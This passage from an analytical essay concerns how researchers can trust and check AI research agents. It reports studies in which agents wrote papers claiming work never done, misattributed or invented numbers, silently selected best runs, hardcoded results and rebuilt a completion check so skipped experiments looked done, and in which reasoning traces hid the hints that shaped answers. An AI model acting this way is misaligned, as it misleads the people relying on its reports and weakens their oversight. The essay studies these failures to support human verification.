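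On the usual view, a scientist who uses an instrument they don't understand is trusting its designers, who know how it works and can answer for their choices. Koskinen argues that deep learning breaks this chain of trust, because no human can grasp everything relevant about how such a system reaches its results. Even the developers can't fully explain how these systems work. In one attack on image classifiers, researchers printed a small colourful patch that made the classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture.

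Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes how scientists work with such systems. Some philosophers have suggested instead that a person and an instrument can form a single extended agent, with the person taking responsibility for the whole. One version requires the person to monitor the instrument, which nobody can fully do with an opaque network. Another drops that requirement, which leaves the person responsible for something they can't oversee.

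Even if nobody understands a system completely, scientists may be able to trust the people who tested it, though those people can answer only for the uses they tested. Mo cites a 2025 comparison of predictions by AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model, with 74 known receptor structures. The model captured the overall shape of the receptors but was often wrong about where other molecules bind to them. The researchers can answer for that comparison, and biologists can learn from it something about where the model's competence ends. But probably nobody has tested the agent on the economist's particular question.

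Mo points out that scientists accept one another's explanations partly because people can be questioned and can lose their reputations or jobs. Agents have no careers to lose, and their answers to questions may not reflect how they reached a result. Mo therefore proposes that software automatically record everything an agent does and that a named person be responsible for verifying each contribution. The protection this gives depends on how well the evidence a person can inspect predicts whether the result is right.

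### Confidence, fluency and length

A user first notices how sure an answer sounds and how fully the agent explains it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People who saw a model's ordinary explanation overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

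The models' internal confidence, the probability they assigned to an answer, distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's judgements did. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of the explanations to match this probability, people became better at telling which answers to doubt. Confident wording can therefore be informative, but only if someone has made it match the model's real chance of being right. The study used short questions and models that developers have since replaced. A long analysis involves hundreds of decisions, so no single probability of this kind covers all of it.

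Fluency is an even weaker sign of sound work when an agent writes equally well about what it has and hasn't done. In the 936-agent experiment, referees that read only the text had trouble telling sound drafts from flawed ones.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can sometimes read it. Researchers test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern.

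*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated this kind of test on newer reasoning models by slipping hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a trace that looked thorough was not necessarily complete.

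Today's models may be more or less open about their reasons, but an economist can repeat the test by running the same analysis several times with a note saying that a senior colleague expects a negative effect, and several times without it. If the estimates shift with the note but the traces never mention it, the traces are leaving out something that influenced the result.

A trace can still expose a problem. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that Owen and Bye asked to match a recent machine-learning technique. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their papers mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, but their transcripts showed that they knew about it. After Owen and Bye removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. An admission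 like this in a trace is a good reason to doubt a result, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is even less useful, because the agent produces a new explanation rather than a record made at the time.

### Papers that did not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared papers written by AI agents with the agents' code and logs. Ten scientists, most of whom had worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate before its output failed. Nobody had a reference answer, so the scientists specified what a successful paper would have to establish. An AI model turned their requirements into task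 descriptions and grading checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. They had the original papers, code and data, as well as internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. They knew the conditions for success in advance. If an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and asked it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

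An AI judge then assessed whether each submission was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 met all three conditions, and 114 failed on honesty. Only one was both honest and complete, and it fell short of the scientist's standard.

Among the papers that failed the integrity check, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agents had never done. Many papers had more than one fault. In one example that Alfaqeeh and colleagues give from the judge's notes, an agent claimed to have trained a network for 400 passes through the data when its logs showed 320. In another, an agent reported ten repetitions of an experiment when it had run nine. Blatant cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting results written directly into the code as if the agents had computed them.

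The headline figure is partly due to a strict rule under which a paper failed if it missed even one item on the integrity checklist. If passing 90 percent of the items were enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, but 104 would still have failed.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity items passed | Items on the scientist's requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
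| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Agents differ greatly, and the newest models did much better on integrity. A user who learned to distrust papers by Claude Opus 5 would have to revise that judgement for Opus 5.5.

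Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on without trying to fix the problem, and in 21 it reduced the task without permission.

A plan is poor evidence of what an agent did, though developers sometimes treat it as a record of the work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then based its completion check on that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never been scheduled. A person comparing the plan with the logs could have found the gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that, across the benchmark, agents failed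 27 percent of the checks on whether they had followed a method stated beforehand.

A plan is most useful before the work begins, when the economist can see whether the agent has understood the question and easily correct any misunderstanding.

The time an agent spent on a paper didn't predict quality either. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5, a gap that reflects differences between the two agents. But even when the same agent wrote the papers, longer runs didn't produce better ones.

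### A judge that also competed

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring contestant. Language models sometimes prefer their own writing, so its first place needs support from other evidence.

Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. The AI judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but a judge that failed every paper would have done the same, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge agreed with the scientists about 80 percent of the time on the major weaknesses that the checklists covered, and about 69 percent of the time on scientific quality. None of the papers was by GPT-6 Astra, so this comparison can't show whether the judge favoured its own work. The integrity check depends on comparing papers with logs, which the scientists were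 not asked to do.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6, and the two agreed on 22. The exact number of failures therefore depends on the judge, but even the more lenient one failed 18, in a sample that deliberately included papers that had passed. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the cleanest results. The second judge was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might be favouritism, but the sample was too small to tell.

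### Tracing a number to its run

Verifying a paper by searching the agent's files for each number can miss most of the unsupported ones. To test this method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 that the evidence did not support. Of those, 47 did appear somewhere in the agent's files, but for a different run, measure or experiment. One paper reported the baseline's accuracy as that of the new method that was supposed to beat it. Another reported the result of a single run as an average over three.

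Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them, but their own control test makes that conclusion less certain. They changed the last digits of reported numbers to make deliberately wrong values, and 88 percent of those also matched something in the files, so an invented number would often have a match too. In one of their examples, a paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. That looks more like coincidence than a copying mistake. The baseline's accuracy, however, almost certainly came from the wrong row.

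Searching for matching values is nearly useless as a check, because it accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers in the samples studied.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it looks for a recorded result with a matching value and compares that result's labels with the words around the number. It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the real value fits better than all of them. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported.

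However, the checker certified only about 23 percent of the numbers in the final test. If one of the economist's reports contained 40 numbers, it would clear about nine and leave 31 to check by hand. Most of those 31 would probably be fine, because more than half of the numbers it did not certify in the test were traceable. A user who treated a lack of certification as evidence of error would rely on the agent much less than they should.

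A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the supported numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. In a separate set not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were supported. The economist could use both to decide which numbers to read first.

The checker's results also give some independent support to GPT-6 Astra's lead. It certified 76 percent of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it could process only four of Astra's papers. The other seven agents ranged from 8 to 17 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 14 percent despite its good integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked mainly at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly.

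Agents could avoid many of these errors by having software insert numbers from the result files instead of retyping them. The experiment could still be flawed, since a paper can accurately report the result of a badly designed regression.

Code and logs can expose some design problems too. Mo describes a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which two automated research systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and selected results after seeing them. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and finding them required the code and full logs. For the economist, a log of the 20 regressions behind one reported estimate may be more informative than the regression table.

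### What a checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can go further, because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45 percent came with formal proof code, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A reader of one of those papers can know that the formal theorem is true without understanding the model or following its argument.

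The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the paper's claim in ordinary language. Definitions are one source of mismatch. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. An agent that overlooked this could prove a theorem about a slightly different quantity from the one in its paper.

The assumptions in a formal proof can also contradict each other. Suppose a paper includes a theorem that every network of a certain type has at least 100 connections. If the formal definition of that type contains two conditions that no network can satisfy together, Lean will accept the proof because no network could break the rule. The formal theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to the networks in the paper.

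OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker rejects a step that gets a sign wrong, but it won't catch a wrong sign in a definition if every later step follows from that definition.

Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, especially if the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. Even with a proof checker, the Anthropic employee who obtained a result on the Riemann hypothesis would have needed a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement was about the right zeros. Deciding whether a result is new or important also still requires human judgement or a literature search.

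### What scientists ask to see

Few research results come with anything like a machine-checked proof, so scientists want to inspect other parts of the work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about using agents in their research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

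Several of the scientists said they check an agent's answers against the original publications instead of accepting its summaries. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. A correct result may still be unusable if the agent read confidential data to get it.

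Omitted sources are particularly hard to spot. A list of references shows what the agent cited, and a log may show what it opened, but neither shows the relevant studies its search missed. The economist could choose a few studies they know should appear and check whether the agent finds them, or run a separate search for evidence against its conclusion.

Ai2 develops research agents and drew the scientists from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews may not represent scientists in general. The interviews record what scientists want to inspect, but they did not test whether inspection helps scientists catch mistakes. Ai2 proposes to study part of this by having scientists help design benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a literature review overlooks contradictory evidence.

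Inspecting an agent's work also takes expertise. Someone who has never cleaned a survey dataset can read every line of an agent's code and still not notice that it counted 99, a code for a missing response, as a real answer. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

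## What users learn from their own experience

People who regularly use an agent form what psychologists call a mental model of where it makes mistakes. The economist might expect mistakes in reports based on small samples and check those first. This mental model will be accurate only if the agent's mistakes follow a pattern and the economist finds out about enough of them.

### Learning a pattern of mistakes

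In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form this picture by having them play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Objects passed along an assembly line, and Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. They saw the result after every choice.

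Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the game chose the rule for defects at random. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In the simplest versions, Marvin failed on every object with a certain pair of features, such as small circles, and on no others. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people online for each version.

Players' choices improved as the game went on. One player lost money on a small red circle and stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles, but kept trusting it on small blue ones. After several more losses, the player worked out that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, and made few mistakes from then on.

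Simple failure patterns were easier to learn. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider.

Players also learned consistent patterns more easily. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and was always right about the rest. Players found this harder but still improved. When Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 percent of the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50 percent.

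The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting was worthwhile on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time. On objects outside the pattern it was right 85 percent of the time, so accepting earned an average of only 1 cent, and players had little to gain by learning to trust it there. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so people in general may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

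An agent's mistakes in research are probably at least as hard to learn to predict as those in the hardest version of the game. A research task has many more features than an object with a size, shape and colour, and the user may not notice the one that predicts the mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake whenever a survey uses an unusual code for missing answers. The failures will seem random if the economist looks only at each report's topic and sample size, but would become predictable if the economist also noted how each survey codes missing answers.

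### Generalising from a few answers

Users have to decide what to give an agent before they have seen it attempt every kind of task, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. To study how people do this, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan told participants whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024). They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

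People were much better at predicting other people's answers than at predicting a language model's. Vafa and colleagues also used the judgements to estimate which questions people would give each model. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them. The larger models' good answers could make people too confident about related questions that the models would get wrong.

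In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux offer the explanation that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. In their experiments, people lowered their expectations too far after an AI failed at something easy for humans, and raised them too far after it succeeded at something hard. This reasoning works well for judging people, since anyone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly do long division.

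Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, but people's habits have probably changed more slowly. An economist who sees an agent run a sophisticated regression may assume that it also read the survey's documentation correctly, because a colleague who could run that regression would rarely misread the documentation.

### Errors nobody looks for

More experience will correct a user's mistaken picture of an agent's competence only if the user finds out about the errors that picture led them to miss. *Confidence in Judgment* (Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, 1978) explains how people can become confident in a skill they don't have. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. If 80 percent of applicants would do the job well, an employer who hires at random will see about 80 percent of their choices succeed, and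 may attribute this to good judgement.

People's own actions can also make their predictions come true. Einhorn later gave the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip him more, and he concludes that he was right.

The economist has the same problem when they check only the reports that look odd. Suppose 40 of the 200 reports are wrong, and the economist checks the 20 that look odd and finds 10 errors. Half of the odd-looking reports are wrong, compared with 20 percent of all the reports, so the economist has some skill at spotting errors. But they have found only a quarter of the errors. The other 30 are in the 180 reports that looked fine, about 17 percent of which are wrong. Since every error the economist knows about was in a report that looked odd, they may conclude that wrong reports usually look odd.

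Even an economist with no skill would find some errors this way. If they picked 20 reports at random, they would find four wrong ones on average, and might remember those four as evidence of skill.

A random audit of the reports that looked fine would probably expose the problem. If the economist checks 20 of the 180, the chance that all 20 are right is

150/180 × 149/179 × … × 131/161 ≈ 0.02.

The audit would therefore miss every error only about 2 percent of the time. On average it would find about three.

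An audit this small shows that there is a problem, but gives only a rough idea of its size. Three errors in 20 reports is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. To estimate the total number of errors in all 200 reports, the economist has to treat the two sets of checks separately, because they checked all 20 reports that looked odd but only a ninth of the 180 that looked fine. Three errors in 20 suggests about 27 errors among those 180. Adding the 10 from the odd-looking reports gives an estimate of 37, close to the true number of 40. Pooling the checks would give 13 errors in 40, or 32.5 percent, which is too high because odd-looking reports make up half of the checks but only a tenth of all the reports.

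Random checks are a slow way to find errors. The economist finds one error for every two odd reports they check, but only one for every six of the others. If they just want to remove as many errors as possible, they should start with the odd ones. But they need random checks to learn how many errors remain and what those errors look like.

### When intuition becomes a skill

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He diagnosed it by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and many of his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients himself.

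Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, tried to settle when people should trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably predict what will happen, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor sign that an intuition is correct.

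A user may meet these conditions for some of an agent's mistakes and not for others. If an agent writes a program that crashes, the developer finds out within seconds, and after many crashes may become good at predicting them. If the program has a security flaw, the developer may find out months later or never. The developer could feel equally confident about predicting both, despite having had practice only with crashes. The economist seldom gets quick feedback on whether a policy estimate is right.

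In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma, without ever telling them the correct diagnoses. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants' trust averaged about 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers found no evidence that it came to match the system's performance more closely as people saw more cases.

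This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 15 cases is not much experience and the statistical models that would have tested the change most directly did not fit the data reliably. Ventura and colleagues also suggest that participants noticed how good the predictions were. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, but only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself. The 31 percent figure doesn't show that people noticed the difference, because the system did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had trusted the system equally.

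### Four shortcuts

Software developers have used agents heavily for longer than most other professionals, and some of their habits limit what they can learn. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Few watched an agent while it worked. Most reviewed the result instead, using four shortcuts they had developed.

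| Shortcut | What it assumes | What the developer may never find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan in place of the work | The agent followed its plan | That it skipped or changed a step |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters | That the code fails in cases nobody tested |
| Skimming the code or a summary of it | Serious problems are easy to see | That a plausible line is wrong |
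| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The agent knows more than the developer | Which tasks in that area it gets wrong |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and thought it looked right, but told an interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed, although agents often make the same errors.

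Developers take these shortcuts because carefully reviewing code is slow, particularly when they did not write it. One said that even changing a font size took a long time because it first required understanding the agent's program. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They did not measure how many errors the shortcuts missed. Twelve of the 17 developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft, and most of the developers had generous access to tools, so other developers may work differently.

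Several of the developers had also learned from experience that agents lose track of the task in long sessions, and one put the limit at 30 minutes to an hour. Others had found that agents do better when a developer breaks a large task into small pieces. Both lessons concern failures that are easy to see. A developer who stops reading the code once the tests pass has no similar way to learn which mistakes the tests miss.

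### Relying on agents more

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic published usage figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

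These users may have learned when to leave the agent alone and when to step in. But the figures have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people discovering how to turn this off. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. And people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusted it from the start.

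How often people approve an agent's actions doesn't show how well they judge them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that many click without reading. That may be true, but a careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. To tell careful users from careless ones, someone would have to check whether the requests they reject are the dangerous ones.

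*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 171 people who use coding agents. Of these, 68 percent said they let AI tools do more as they gain experience, and 36 percent said they trust the tools more than themselves for many tasks. Respondents who used agents more also tended to trust them more. Experience may build trust, or people who trust agents may choose to use them more, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

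Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Among the other developers the figure was 67 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of all respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

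Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent often did so for some actions, compared with 43 percent of developers who hadn't heard of any problems. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

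The survey also asked how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2 percent. If developers had all learned that agents were competent at the same activities and not at others, they should have agreed more about where to give agents freedom. But an agent's competence may vary within an activity, for example between easy and hard tests. Developers also use different agents and face different consequences if something goes wrong. The result suggests that personal habit matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that developers have learned nothing.

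Developers seem to learn from problems they notice, as those who restart long sessions did. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check with them when it used more than they expected, compared with 20 percent of the others. But half of the respondents said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

### More acceptance and more flaws

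The surveys recorded what developers said they accept, but not whether the accepted work was good. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured one part of the work's quality using logs from almost 18,000 real coding sessions. They compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the final code with sessions in which the developer also wrote some.

| | Agent wrote nearly all the code | Developer and agent both wrote code |
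|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's code that developers kept | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| New security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Developers who left nearly all the writing to the agent kept more of its code, and the resulting code had about three times as many security flaws per line. Yet users of Claude Code objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46 percent of their prompts, regardless of how much of the code it wrote. They probably objected to problems they could see, and many security flaws have no visible effect until someone exploits them.

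Baumann and colleagues point out that developers who left the writing to the agent may have kept more code because it suited their needs better, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were less careful. The two groups of sessions may also have produced different kinds of program, and the scanner used to count flaws detects only certain types of flaw. But someone who looked only at how much code developers kept would have concluded that the agent did better work when it wrote nearly everything.

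An economist who accepts more of an agent's reports each month may be accepting more wrong reports as well as more right ones, as people did with the used-car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, so the increase doesn't show that the economist's judgement is improving. To find out, the economist would have to check a sample of the reports they accept and a sample of those they reject. Their judgement has improved if the share of right reports rises among those they accept but not among those they reject. If the share rises equally in both, the agent has probably improved, and the economist's judgement may not have.

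### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge even how much time an agent saves them, which seems much easier to notice than a subtle error. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had shortened their work by 20 percent.

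The developers did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Doing many more tasks would not have shown them this. METR could make the comparison only because it had assigned the tasks at random.

Newer tools probably do save developers time. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4 percent less for 47 new ones, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial's feedback was therefore selective too, since it was missing some of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

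People's own estimates are still much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. This can't be compared directly with the trial, because the respondents were different people using newer tools. But METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they were more cautious because they knew about the 2025 result.

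### Habits that supply the missing feedback

The economist can also check reports at random every month. Suppose they receive 200 reports like these each month, and check five of the 180 that look fine as well as the 20 that look odd. Each month, there is about a 40 percent chance that all five will be right. After four months, the chance that these random checks have found no errors is about 2.5 percent. The economist should choose the five with a random number generator, because someone who picks "at random" by eye may avoid reports that look long or tedious to check.

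Before each check, the economist can write down how likely they think the report is to be right. Without this record, they may later believe they doubted every report that turned out to be wrong. After a few dozen checks, they can compare the error rate of the reports they felt sure about with that of the reports they doubted. If the rates are the same, their doubts aren't helping them identify the wrong reports.

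Users can also keep a log of the reports they have checked, noting each one's sample size, type of data and method, and whether it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a running record of errors could help people learn more complicated patterns than they can remember. The log should include reports that turned out to be right, because ten failures with survey data are weak evidence of a problem with surveys if 80 percent of all the reports used them. If a pattern emerges, users should test it on new reports before relying on it, because among dozens of recorded features, one or two will seem to predict errors by chance.

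To find out whether the agent saves time, the economist can copy METR's design. They could list their next 20 tasks, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use the agent, and time them all, including any checking and repairs. Listing the tasks before tossing the coin prevents them from leaving out those they would hate to do by hand. Twenty tasks will reveal only a large difference, but the economist can keep adding tasks to detect a smaller one.

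These checks are useful only if the economist can tell a right report from a wrong one. In an area they don't know well, they would need to ask a colleague who does. For some questions, they can also record the agent's answer and check it later. For example, if an agent estimates this year's employment from early survey data, the economist can compare the estimate with the government's final figures once they are published.

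## How the skill of using and doubting an instrument is passed on

Besides learning from their own mistakes with the agent, the economist could read advice written by a colleague who has used it for a year, or watch that colleague work. Studies of laboratories suggest that watching matters more than it seems, because scientists with full written instructions have often failed at an experiment until they spent time with someone who could do it.

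### What instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers that way. For a given lean, the radius of the curve they ride must be proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

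Some unwritten skills are hard to put into words, while others could be written down but haven't been. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. The last column gives examples of how each might arise with an agent.

| Kind | Why people don't pass it on in writing | Possible example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | They want to keep it secret, or a journal has no room for it | A consultancy keeps its best prompts private |
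| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told | A colleague always opens the raw data first and never thinks to mention it |
| Ostensive | Pointing works better than describing | What a suspiciously tidy table of results looks like |
| Unrecognised | Nobody knows that it matters | Starting a new session for each task happens to prevent errors |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Noticing that a sentence in a report doesn't quite make sense |

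Unrecognised knowledge can become explicit as people understand an experiment better, but philosophers disagree about whether uncognizable knowledge ever can. In a later book, Collins placed an important part of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals (reviewed in Taber, 2013). An economist's sense of which sample restrictions the profession would accept may be this kind of knowledge, picked up from years of seminars and referee reports.

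### A laser nobody could build from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and even then their first attempts often failed. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of people who worked from a circuit diagram and left the lead from a capacitor too long.

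The scientists who had working lasers could not have written complete instructions, because they did not know everything that mattered. One of the Canadians noticed that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Scientists could also be too strict about things that mattered little. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group could not machine them that precisely. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

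Collins heard twice about failed attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had built the laser itself.

Some of the silence was deliberate, because several laboratories saw one another as competitors and answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. One scientist described this as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This secrecy makes it harder to tell how much of the trouble came from skills that are hard to write down. Collins also chose a new field, where few people had learned the relevant skills as students. He did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors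 to ask whether the tolerances were right.

### The ringing of sapphire

The sapphire case shows more clearly how people learn when to distrust a reading. Physicists use a number called the quality factor, or Q, to measure how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. A vibration at frequency f shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size after Q/(πf) seconds. At 40,000 vibrations a second, that takes about 53 minutes if Q is 400 million, but less than 3 minutes if Q is 20 million.

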